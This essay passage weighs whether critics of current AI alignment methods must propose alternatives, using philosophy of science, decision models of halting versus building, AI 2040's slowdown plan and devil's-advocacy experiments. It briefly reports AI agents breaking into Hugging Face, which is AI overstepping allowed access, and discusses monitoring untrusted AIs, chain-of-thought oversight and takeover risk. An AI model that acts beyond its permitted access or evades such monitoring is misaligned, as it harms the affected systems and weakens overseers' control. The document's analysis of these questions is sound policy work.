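The philosopher Kyle Stanford gave a historical reason to take the catch-all seriously. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported about as well as the ones they held. Later scientists accepted some of the theories their predecessors had missed. One of his examples is Charles Darwin's account of heredity, in which every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs. Stanford argued that Darwin never seriously conceived of the possibility that parents and children are alike because both develop from the same inherited material. If scientists as good as Darwin missed such theories, today's scientists are probably missing some too.

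Philosophers disagree about how much Stanford's New Induction adds to older arguments. According to Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, Juha Saatsi thinks Stanford mostly recombined two familiar arguments, that evidence never settles which theory is true and that most past theories turned out false. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, defended Stanford and thought he had found something important about science. *A conceptual problem for Stanford’s New Induction* raises another objection, that nobody has said precisely which unconceived alternatives are relevant. This matters because an alternative that fits the evidence badly does not threaten current theories.

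If Stanford is right, Savage's advice is risky, because scientists have often sincerely judged "something else" to be improbable when it was true. But this argument helps critics of a particular method less than they might hope. Suppose it persuades someone to lower their starting probability for the developer's claim from 0.8 to 0.5. With the evenly spread catch-all, seven failures then lower it to 0.40, which changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, as before. Stanford's history is a reason for less confidence at the outset, but it doesn't make a vague criticism more precise. The history also applies to critics who argue that a method must fail because they can't think of a way for it to succeed.

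### The no alternatives argument

There is also an argument that the lack of an alternative is evidence in a theory's favour. Physicists have trusted string theory partly because they have looked hard for something else and found nothing. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, worked out when this reasoning is valid. Let $T$ be the claim that a theory agrees with all past and future observations, and $F$ the fact that scientists have searched for alternatives for a long time, with considerable energy, and found none. They proved that

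$$P(T\mid F)>P(T)$$

under five assumptions about the number of alternatives that exist and the difficulty of the problem. Difficulty here includes how clever the scientists are and what resources they have.

They assumed that the failed search affects the theory's chances only by changing how many alternatives people think there are, and that the number of alternatives is independent of how difficult the problem is. They also assumed that a larger number never makes scientists likelier to find no alternative, or the existing theory likelier to be right, and that greater difficulty never makes scientists likelier to find one. People must be uncertain how many alternatives there are, and the number must affect both the search and the theory's chances to some degree. The result holds even if there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as nobody is certain that there are.

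The theorem shows that the theory gains some support, which may be very little. As another invented example, suppose it is equally likely that a theory has no alternatives or that it has many. The theory has an 80% chance of being right if there are none and a 20% chance if there are many, so its overall chance is 50%. Let $s$ be the probability that scientists would find nothing even if there were many alternatives. After an unsuccessful search,

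$$P(T\mid F)=0.2+\frac{0.6}{1+s}$$

The theory's chance rises to 75% if the search was thorough and $s$ is 10%, but only to 52% if the search was thin and $s$ is 90%. More generally, Dawid and colleagues made the point that failure to find an alternative also supports the hypothesis that the problem is too hard for current science, and may support it more strongly than it supports the theory.

Critics' lack of a good method to offer is weak evidence that none exists, because alignment is a young field with few researchers, and their search so far could easily have missed one. ARC's prize contest drew 197 proposals, but all addressed one problem, how to get a model to report what it knows. For alignment as a whole, Soares could list only about a dozen approaches, far fewer than the hundred he thought might make the odds favourable.

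Alignment research also lacks the kind of record that would strengthen the no alternatives argument. Dawid and colleagues suggested that if similar theories in the same research programme have often made successful predictions, scientists have some reason to think that alternatives are rare. Tushar Menon objected that the argument is significant only for people who start with contrived beliefs about the number of alternatives. Dawid replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the beliefs the argument needs are plausible in a successful research field. Developers have a record of success with today's models, but nobody has one with systems much more capable than people.

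Two assumptions of the no alternatives argument are also doubtful for alignment. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, drew attention to the assumption that the number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty of the problem, and proved a more general version of the theorem. In alignment, the number and the difficulty may well be related, since a problem can be hard because few methods would solve it.

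The more doubtful assumption is that a theory is never likelier to be right when it has more alternatives. This is sensible for theories about nature, because some theory must be right, and the fewer candidates there are, the better the chances of the one scientists have. With methods, though, it is possible that none works. Many drugs relieve headaches, which makes it fairly likely that a new painkiller will work too. If chemists have searched for decades without finding a drug that works against some other disease, most people would bet against the next one. Having many alternatives may therefore be a sign that the problem is easy. If the 80% and the 20% in the example are swapped to reflect this, a thorough search that finds no alternative lowers the chance that the existing method works from 50% to about 25%.

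A developer who argues that the present approach must be the best bet because critics have nothing better should therefore explain why alignment is more like finding a true theory than like finding a cure. The critics' lack of an alternative is evidence about whether a good one exists only if they have looked for one. MIRI looked for years, and its failure is slight evidence that good methods are rare. That could mean either that the present approach is one of the few that work or that nobody has found one that works yet.

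## Choosing between continuing, searching and halting when no replacement exists

Someone who expects a method to fail and knows of no replacement can wait or look for something better instead of continuing with it. A pessimistic argument can therefore change a decision without supplying a new method, as long as it makes continuing look worse than waiting or searching.

### Building or waiting

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to build a system much more capable than people. Success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.4, which means that the developer would give it up for a gamble only if the gamble had more than a 40% chance of success. If present methods work with probability $p$, building is worth

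$$p\times 1+(1-p)\times 0=p$$

so the developer should build if $p$ is above 0.4 and wait if it is below. At first the developer puts $p$ at 0.5 and decides to build. Then a critic persuades them that it is only 0.1, and they should wait. The critic has added nothing to their options, since they could have waited all along.

A developer can have good reason to wait even if they think the critic is probably wrong. If they think the critic's argument is sound with probability $a$, the chance of success is $0.5-0.4a$, which drops below 0.4 once $a$ is above 0.25.

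The result depends heavily on the value of waiting. If that value is 0.05, the developer should build whether or not the critic is right, and if it is 0.6, the developer should never have planned to build. People disagree a lot about it. S.K., who would refuse an 80% chance of utopia if it came with a 20% chance of genocide, must value waiting at more than 0.8. Someone dying of a disease that advanced AI might cure could reasonably value it much less.

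A developer who controls whether the system gets built can choose not to build it, even if critics propose no replacement. That developer therefore already has the minimum of two options that, as supporters of the comparative view rightly say, a decision needs.

### Where a researcher should work

The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose a researcher who works on the current approach would raise its chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. They could instead look for a new approach, with a 5% chance of finding one that raises the chance of success by 3 points. The search is worth $0.05\times 3=0.15$ points, so the researcher should continue with the current approach. If a critic then shows that this work does only half as much good as people thought, continuing is worth 0.1 points and searching is better, even though nobody has a replacement agenda to offer yet.

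Write $m$ for the value of staying, $q$ for the chance that the search succeeds and $V$ for the value of what it would find. Searching is better if

$$q>\frac{m}{V}$$

which means that $q$ has to be above 6.7% before the critic's argument and above 3.3% after it. The argument changes the choice only for someone whose estimate of $q$ falls between those figures. That is a narrow range for a number nobody knows. Doubling $q$ has the same effect as doubling $V$ or halving $m$, but a researcher may have a fair idea of how useful their present work is, while the chance of finding an unknown method could be 0.5% or 20%. At 20% they should already have left. At 0.5% the critic would have to show that over nine-tenths of the supposed value of their present work was an illusion.

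The choice also depends on which methods the critic's argument counts against. An argument that misaligned models can learn to pass tests counts mainly against methods that rely on testing, but an argument that people will get only one attempt at aligning a very powerful system counts against new methods too. If this second argument halves the value of searching as well, staying is worth 0.1 points and searching 0.075, so the researcher should stay despite being much more pessimistic about both options.

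Even if searching is better for one researcher, the whole field should not necessarily switch. Suppose the searchers work independently and only the first discovery counts. The $n$th searcher then adds $0.15\times 0.95^{\,n-1}$ points, because one of the others may already have found something. This is above 0.1 for the first eight searchers but just below it for the ninth, who would do better to stay with the current approach.

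A search also has to succeed before developers build a dangerous system. If the 5% is the chance of finding something in the five years before they do, delaying the system by another fifteen years raises the chance to $1-0.95^4$, or about 19%. Someone who favours a new search therefore has a reason to favour delay.

### From technical agendas to a halt

In 2022, Soares did not think a halt could replace technical work. When he criticised other people's research agendas that year, he wrote that global coordination was not on track and that technical solutions were still necessary. His colleague Yudkowsky had little hope for technical solutions either. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky published a post on 1 April 2022 announcing, supposedly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going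 to solve alignment.

By September 2025, when Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they were asking for a halt instead of a better technical agenda. They argued that people will have only one chance to align a superintelligence, because a failure would leave nobody to correct it, and that engineers almost never solve a hard problem on the first attempt. They compared today's alignment researchers to alchemists.

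Soares could make this change without deciding that coordination had become likely. If he thinks each technical agenda is almost certain to fail, he only has to believe that a halt is more likely to succeed than any of them.

They want a strict halt. According to Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), the book argues that it should be illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Developers use tens of thousands of such chips to train a leading model. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), their MIRI colleague Aaron Scher described a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, ban large training runs and restrict some research. He acknowledged that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

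*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI that would last until the field is justifiably confident that it can resume without risking catastrophe, which might take decades. So people who want this kind of halt have a positive agenda in two of the senses of the phrase. They propose a course of action and set a test that any later solution has to pass, but they leave finding that solution to others.

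### What waiting costs and how it can fail

Waiting does harm even if everything goes well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a great many people would die during a twenty-year halt of diseases that AI could have cured.

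A halt can also collapse, and then somebody builds the system anyway, perhaps in a hurry. A more careful estimate of the value of waiting has to include both possibilities. Let $h$ be the chance that the halt lasts as long as it needs to, $s$ the chance that people then build the system successfully, $d$ the share of the value lost through delay, and $r$ the chance of success if the halt breaks down. The value of waiting is

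$$W=h\,s\,(1-d)+(1-h)\,r$$

If the halt is as likely to last as not, success afterwards has a chance of 80%, delay costs a tenth of the value and a broken halt leaves an 8% chance of success, then

$$W=0.5\times 0.8\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.08=0.40$$

as in the first example. These numbers are invented too, but they make it possible to see which assumptions matter. For someone who accepts the pessimist's 0.1 as the value of building now, the comparison looks like this:

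| Assumption changed | Value of waiting | Value of building now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Delay costs half the value of success | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| The halt has only a 10% chance of lasting | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Success after a lasting halt has only a 20% chance | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| The halt has a 10% chance of lasting, and success afterwards a 20% chance | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Changing a single assumption does not reverse the choice between halting and continuing. A pessimist can think that a halt will very probably collapse and still prefer to try one, because building now looks so bad. But if they also think that decades of research would probably find nothing, waiting no longer has an advantage. A pessimist who believes that alignment is close to impossible would need a different argument for a halt, for example that a world without superintelligence is good enough to keep for as long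 as possible.

If only one developer stops, however, other companies will carry on, so $h$ is close to zero and waiting is worth about 0.08, slightly less than building. A developer who is more careful than its rivals then has a reason to continue even if it fully accepts the pessimist's argument. This reasoning is convenient, since every developer can think itself more careful than the others. It also assumes that the developer's work does not push its rivals to go faster. If the others would slow down without it, and that would raise their chance of success from 8% to 12%, the developer should stop.

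So a pessimist can sensibly want all developers to stop together without expecting any one of them to stop first.

### MacAskill's criticism and the reply

In his review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill objected to the halt itself. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes him calling a halt extremely unlikely. He thought it could do harm if governments carried it out badly, because stopping the leading companies would give others time to catch up and could leave more competitors in the race if development resumed before anyone had solved alignment. He also thought the proposal distracted people from technical and governance work they could do now.

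Rob Bensinger, who had written up MIRI's challenge to developers in 2022, wrote the reply. MacAskill answered in the comments that Bensinger had misunderstood him. MacAskill considered the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, giving 1% to 40% as an example range. He wanted an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, taking many measures that each help a little, including some that slow AI progress. He worried that calls for a decades-long ban would make people give up. He had once tried to persuade someone who could have doubled charitable spending on AI safety, but failed because the person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, which they considered stupid.

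One commenter thought the smaller measures were beside the point. They asked how such measures could add up to delaying AGI by several decades or building an AGI that doesn't kill everyone. They also asked why proposing a plan that would work couldn't be one of these measures.

Much of this dispute comes from different estimates of $p$. Suppose someone thinks that building now has a 90% chance of going well. Even if a halt were certain to last and raised that chance to 99%, the same one-tenth loss from delay would reduce its value to 0.89, slightly below the 0.9 from building now, so this person has no reason to campaign for a halt. For someone who puts $p$ at 0.1, a lasting halt with an 80% chance of success afterwards raises the value from 0.1 to 0.72. If campaigning makes such a halt even one percentage point likelier, it adds about 0.6 points, so this person should prefer it to the search,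 which adds 0.15 points.

MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident in the inadequacy of present work as to conclude that only a global moratorium would make a meaningful difference. The building calculation doesn't require that much confidence. Waiting can still be the better choice even if present work raises $p$ from 0.05 to 0.1. Yudkowsky and Soares had made the stronger claim, though. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, told Bensinger that much weaker claims were what mattered for decisions. He added that the book emphasised near-certain extinction, so it was reasonable for MacAskill to respond to that.

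Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident in his reading of MacAskill. From what Shlegeris told him, he thought the two sides agreed on most of what he cared about, such as that a slowdown would be good in principle and that governments should monitor large stocks of AI chips. He said this mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20–50% or something much worse. But if success is worth 1 and failure 0, someone who puts the risk at 20% should favour waiting only if they value it at more than 0.8. Someone who values waiting at 0.4 should build if the risk is 50% and wait if it is 95%. The exact risk is therefore unimportant only to people who think waiting is nearly as good as success.

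### Other reviews of the book

Collier's main complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares base their call for a halt on a premise they barely defend, that AI will jump suddenly from below human ability to far above it. If it does, nothing people learn from today's systems will help much with the one that makes the jump. She thinks most people in the field expect enough continuity between present and future systems for useful work to be possible now. In response to an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky told her that his argument did not depend on a sudden jump, but she disagreed.

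Her point also applies to the building calculation, which treats building as a single gamble. If progress is gradual, a developer can build a slightly more capable system, see what goes wrong, and then decide whether to go further. This is worth more than a single gamble with the same overall chance of success, because the developer can stop before the worst outcome. But this advantage depends on the failures at each step being visible and small enough to survive, and on the developer actually stopping.

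The blogger Scott Alexander recommended the book but was less confident in its conclusions. In *Book Review*, he wrote that more moderate people want to keep AI companies honest and transparent, help the responsible ones stay competitive, study AI systems' goals and decide what to do once the danger is clearer. He wrote that MIRI thinks this plan is like wearing a hard hat to protect against an asteroid, and guessed that its leaders put the chance of extinction at around 95–99%.

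Transformer's *Book Review* complained mostly about the style of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but also found a gap in its argument. They compare AI's future power over people with people's power over other animals, but the reviewer thought they had not explained why people keep monkeys around.

Kraus, as his title suggests, thought the case for doom depended on unsettled questions. That is a good reason to doubt that Yudkowsky and Soares should be so confident, but a much weaker reason to reject their book's recommendation, because with the numbers in the first example, a 25% chance that the pessimist is right was enough to change the decision. Someone who thinks the questions are open and values waiting fairly highly may have to accept the recommendation.

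### AI 2040 and the case for slowing down

A slowdown is an alternative to both a halt and a race. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a detailed proposal for a slowdown. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). They present it as a recommendation, not a forecast, and call it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In their scenario, developers would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

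Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains how the deal works in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Because the two countries cannot rely on each other's promises, they take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres, and move them all to sites that both sides can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips.

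The governments then let companies train more capable systems, but only up to a limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the greatest human experts and use huge numbers of them to work on alignment. The systems need not be fully aligned yet, because people keep them in guarded data centres and have other AI systems watch everything they do. People go further only when they are very sure that the systems are aligned.

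The plan is faster than MIRI's halt because the AI Futures Project thinks a long halt would be dangerous. Arms control treaties tend to break down. Alexander points out that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, ran into trouble in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A government could also use the missing 1.5% of chips for a secret project, which the AI Futures Project thinks would take more than a decade to become decisive. Chips and training methods also keep improving, so a university laboratory might one day train a system that now needs a data centre the size of a city. A long halt would also delay AI's help against other dangers, such as engineered pandemics.

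The first problem grows quickly with time. For example, a treaty with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. A halt that needs thirty years would have to improve the chance of eventual success a great deal to make up for this. *Executive summary*, a shorter account of the scenario, says that a full shutdown would plausibly collapse within about a decade.

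But the slowdown is faster because people would use AI systems they don't fully trust to work out how to make AI systems trustworthy, as OpenAI proposed in 2022, and critics of the current approach doubt that this can work. People would have much more time and much better security than any developer has now, and neither country would fear that the other was about to win. If the critics are right that people can't recognise good alignment research when an AI system produces it, ten years of such research might still leave people confident in a method that doesn't work. A pessimist who thinks this likely should prefer the longer halt despite its greater chance of collapse.

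The politics may also be harder than in the scenario. One reader commented that American leaders would first have to accept that AI and relations with China were a single problem, and that a government that accepted this might simply take over the AI companies.

Kokotajlo told Alexander that the plan was meant as a floor for other proposals. Alexander asks readers to judge politicians' ideas about AI by whether they lead anywhere as good, and to demand something better if they don't. Alignment critics face a version of this demand. But someone who found a cheap way to hide chips would have shown that $h$ is lower than people thought for any deal that relies on such inspections, even if they had no other treaty to propose.

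The slowdown would not feel slow to most people. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that he expects the economy to keep doubling roughly every year during the slowdown. If he is right, people would lose much less from the delay than from a complete halt.

### How developers' positions moved in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both came to accept that developers might have to slow down. In June, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, a week after Anthropic made a similar statement, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, leaders of both companies went further.

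Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns to become common until developers shared safety standards. He had no replacement for current methods. He described the weaknesses of the two main kinds of alignment training, and said that OpenAI could rely less and less on reading models' chains of thought, which had been its main way to check whether the training worked. He took all this as a reason to slow down and keep improving the same methods.

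Pachocki also gave two reasons against stopping, and he thought the stronger was that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI systems, for example by securing computer networks before attackers break into them. If some developers will continue regardless, waiting leaves everyone else less protected. He still thought this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

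His second reason is that progress on alignment has usually come together with progress in AI generally. Developers could monitor chains of thought, for example, only after they had built models that reason in words. He also doubted that people could develop a good theory of how models generalise from their training without help from more powerful AI. If that is true, $s$ might rise very slowly during a halt that froze AI at its present level. But this evidence comes from a period when almost all the money went into building more capable systems, and nobody has tried putting the same effort into alignment alone.

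Amodei opposed the pause proposed in 2023 because nobody could answer the question "what would you do with the extra time?" In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he says that studying alignment in 2023's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that current models are an excellent source of insight and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He also has new reasons to worry, because AI systems are speeding up the development of their successors and the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have done enormous damage if they had been more capable.

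With his question in 2023, he demanded a positive agenda, in this case a research programme to fill the pause. That was reasonable to ask of people who wanted a pause so that alignment could catch up. But they could also have used the time to negotiate inspections and develop the technology for them, which Alexander says would take another year or two. That work did not depend on having better models to study.

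Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should slow down, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Amodei insisted that China must not overtake the United States in the meantime and supported tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China.

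At the end of November he published an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that it includes a possible 60-to-90-day waiting period before companies can use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

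Some critics thought this was far too little. Andrew Yoon, of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, said nothing in the proposal would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argued that regulators could not judge models one at a time because nobody knows how to reliably measure how dangerous a model will become. Companies might then continue as before with official approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive regulation.

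In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wanted him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. His answer would separate the first reason from the other two. If he said yes, his objection would be mainly that $h$ is too low, and better inspections might change his mind. If he said no, he would have to defend his estimate of $p$.

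Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. By his account, a critic could therefore get Anthropic to stop by convincing him of this, without proposing another way to build AI. But thezvi could find no explanation of why Amodei thinks building AI safely is possible now, or of how he would find out if he were wrong.

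## Experiments on criticism with and without a counterproposal

Experiments can help determine whether criticism without an alternative usually changes decisions and improves them. Management researchers took up the question in 1969, when Richard Mason compared ways of challenging a company's strategic plan.

A devil's advocate attacks a plan and proposes nothing in its place. In dialectical inquiry, the critic proposes a counterplan based on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate. Mason preferred dialectical inquiry, partly because a devil's advocate who destroys a plan leaves the managers without one. Richard Cosier, in *Dialectical Inquiry in Strategic Planning* (1981), thought managers were being urged to adopt dialectical inquiry before anyone had shown that it worked better.

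### Critiques and counterplans on paper

Cosier and his colleagues tested the two methods by giving people written advice. Simko (1992), in *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies*, describes one experiment in which 108 business undergraduates each ran a small imaginary shop that sold two products, making decisions about prices, advertising and so on over eight rounds. After the second round, some received an expert's plan, some the plan with a critique, and some the plan with a counterplan. A control group received nothing. The experiment used three different simulated markets. In all three, students given the critique made more profit than those given the counterplan or the plan alone, and in two they also made more than the control group.

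Charles Schwenk ran a similar experiment in 1982 and added a condition in which students received both a critique and a counterplan. His four conditions cover every combination:

| | No counterplan | Counterplan |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | Expert advice | Dialectical inquiry |
| Critique | Devil's advocacy | Combined method |

Students in the two conditions with a critique did better than students in the two without one, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the critique.

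The reason, Cosier and Schwenk suggested, is that someone who receives two opposed plans may simply choose between them, while someone who receives a critique has to go back to the data and work out which assumptions are sound. For example, if customers care about both price and quality, but one plan assumes they care only about price and the other assumes they care only about quality, then even the better plan contains a false assumption.

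Michael Chanin and Harold Shapiro objected that a counterplan with no critique was not dialectical inquiry, since Mason described the method as including a debate in which each side attacks the other's assumptions. They thought Schwenk's combined method had reinvented dialectical inquiry. Simko made the same complaint about a study in which planners at the charity United Way got their materials by post and worked alone. Judges most consistently gave the lowest ratings to plans by people who had seen a counterplan. Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, also suggested that the order in which people saw the materials might have influenced some of the results.

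These are good objections to Cosier's verdict on dialectical inquiry, but they matter less for the dispute over alignment. People who demand an alternative from critics want it in addition to the criticism, so the most relevant comparison is between devil's advocacy and Schwenk's combined method, and neither of those was clearly better.

### The experiment of 1986

David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, had MBA students criticise each other's plans face to face. The students worked in small groups on a written case about a company's strategy. Each group had to recommend what the company should do and list the assumptions behind its advice.

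In the groups using dialectical inquiry, half the members wrote recommendations and the assumptions behind them. The other half wrote opposing assumptions and used them to build a counterplan. The two halves then debated until they agreed on which assumptions to keep, and based their final recommendations on those. In the devil's advocacy groups, the second half only criticised what the first half had written. The first half revised its work and presented it for more criticism until everyone could accept it. A third set of groups discussed the case freely and tried to reach a consensus.

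Judges who taught and studied management rated the groups' recommendations and assumptions. The students filled in questionnaires about how critically they had examined their ideas, whether they accepted the decision, and whether they wanted to keep working together.

Both kinds of structured criticism led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. Judges rated the assumptions from dialectical inquiry, which includes a counterplan, above those from devil's advocacy. This makes sense, since half of each dialectical inquiry group had to write down a rival set. But the experimenters found no such advantage for the recommendations, which are what a company would act on. Members of the consensus groups were happier with their groups and more willing to accept the decision.

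Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, looked at where the improvement came from. Groups that used either form of criticism made better recommendations than their members did on average when working alone. According to Simko, the groups' recommendations were also better than the best member's. The consensus groups did not improve significantly on either their average member or their best one.

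Managers may not behave like students, so Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, recruited middle managers whose careers were advancing quickly. Both forms of criticism again led to better decisions than consensus did, and this time the researchers found no differences between the two. Managers in the criticism groups reported accepting the decision less readily than those in consensus groups. With practice, groups made better decisions, reacted better to the process and took less time.

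Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design with a computer game in which teams run competing firms, and got a different result. Teams using dialectical inquiry spent more on factories and research than teams using devil's advocacy or consensus. Chanin and Simko counted this as better long-term positioning, but spending more is not always wise, and they did not report the firms' profits. They also found that participants were more satisfied with the two forms of criticism than with consensus, the opposite of the 1986 result.

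They had only four student teams and two teams of managers for each method. With four teams per method, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is more than two standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research. Differences found in such small experiments are likely to be exaggerated.

### Putting the studies together

Schwenk's meta-analysis of the experiments, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), found that people who received a devil's advocate's critique did better than people who received only an expert's recommendation. It did not show the same advantage for dialectical inquiry on ill-structured problems, where even the options are unclear. It also did not show that either method was better than the other.

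These experiments found no difference between the methods, though they should have found one if a counterplan made criticism far more useful. This doesn't prove that the methods work equally well, especially since researchers carried out the same procedure in such different ways.

*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from the fifty years after Mason's. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while the case studies and field studies in companies supported dialectical inquiry. Most participants in the experiments were students, while those in the field were practising managers, so one could read this as evidence that experienced people get more from a counterplan.

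But the field studies are weak evidence for that. In one, Mason and Ian Mitroff led executives at a company they called Majestic Metals through two rounds of debate and concluded that the executives understood their assumptions better afterwards. Simko, who favours dialectical inquiry himself, notes that these studies did not compare it with other methods. Executives might learn a lot from spending days examining their assumptions with two enthusiastic researchers, whatever procedure they used.

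Mitroff thought the experimenters had missed the purpose of the method. He wanted it to help managers discover options nobody had considered, and believed experiments were better suited to choosing among options once people had a reasonable set. This is a fair reason to want counterplans, but a critic who offers none can also prompt people to look for new options. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) reports an experiment in which groups using devil's advocacy considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation.

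Simko tried to keep the counterplan while making people less attached to it. In his "dialectical exchange", each half of a group writes a plan, then argues for the other half's plan. Groups using this method did about as well as those using ordinary dialectical inquiry and reported much less conflict. Both did better than consensus groups. He left devil's advocacy out of these experiments, so they don't show whether the second plan was needed.

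### Assigned and genuine critics

In experiments, a devil's advocate usually criticises on the experimenter's instructions. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared this assigned criticism with real disagreement among 201 employees and managers. People who have provisionally chosen an option tend to look for information that supports it. This bias was weaker in groups whose members actually preferred different options, and such disagreement prevented it more effectively than appointing a devil's advocate. Disagreement seems to work partly by making people less confident in their first choice.

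Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) that people who faced someone with a sincere minority opinion came up with more and better solutions than people who faced someone playing devil's advocate.

This matters for the written dissents in OpenAI's safety reviews. If the company assigns one to someone who privately thinks the training run is safe, the dissent may be less useful than one from a worried colleague, even if that colleague has no better way to run the training.

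Real dissenters in these experiments usually have an alternative, since they prefer another option, but their dissent can improve a group's decision even when that option is wrong. In *Dissent and Group Decision Quality*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates, dividing the information so that no member could identify the best candidate alone. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed did better, even when every member's favourite was wrong, because they discussed the information more thoroughly. They did better still if one member had initially favoured the best candidate.

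So a wrong alternative can be useful to a group willing to argue about it. A field that took only promising agendas seriously would lose that benefit. The experiment is less informative about critics who prefer none of the options, because every group member had to favour one of the four candidates.

### Corrections and replacement explanations

Research on how people respond to corrections provides stronger evidence that offering an alternative helps. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that paint and gas cylinders had been stored carelessly in a closet. A later one said that the closet had been empty. Readers remembered the correction, but many still mentioned the paint when they answered questions such as why there had been so much smoke. When the messages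 also suggested arson as another cause, people relied on the paint much less.

The usual explanation is that people prefer an account they know to be faulty over an incomplete one. Later meta-analyses broadly fit this. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*, combined 32 studies and found that corrections work better when they are coherent, and that on average only a small effect of the misinformation remains after correction. Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, found that more detailed corrections had larger effects but, unexpectedly, were also associated with more persistent misinformation, so adding detail does not reliably correct the error.

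A critic who wants to be believed should therefore offer a replacement for what they reject. But the readers were wrong to keep blaming the paint. If the closet was empty, paint in it cannot have caused the fire, whether or not anyone knows what did. The arson explanation made the correction easier to accept but no truer. The story was also fictional, so an invented explanation was enough to persuade people.

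Sometimes a rival explanation does justify a change of mind. Suppose nobody has checked the closet, and an investigator thinks the fire was 80% likely to be due to paint and 20% likely to be arson. The investigator then finds petrol-soaked rags, which are ten times as likely to be there if the cause was arson. The odds become

$$\frac{P(\text{paint})}{P(\text{arson})}=\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{1}{10}=0.4$$

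and the probability of paint falls to about 29%. The rags account for this change. If someone had merely said the word "arson" to an investigator who had already considered it, the odds should have stayed at four to one, although in practice people might well have found the paint less convincing.

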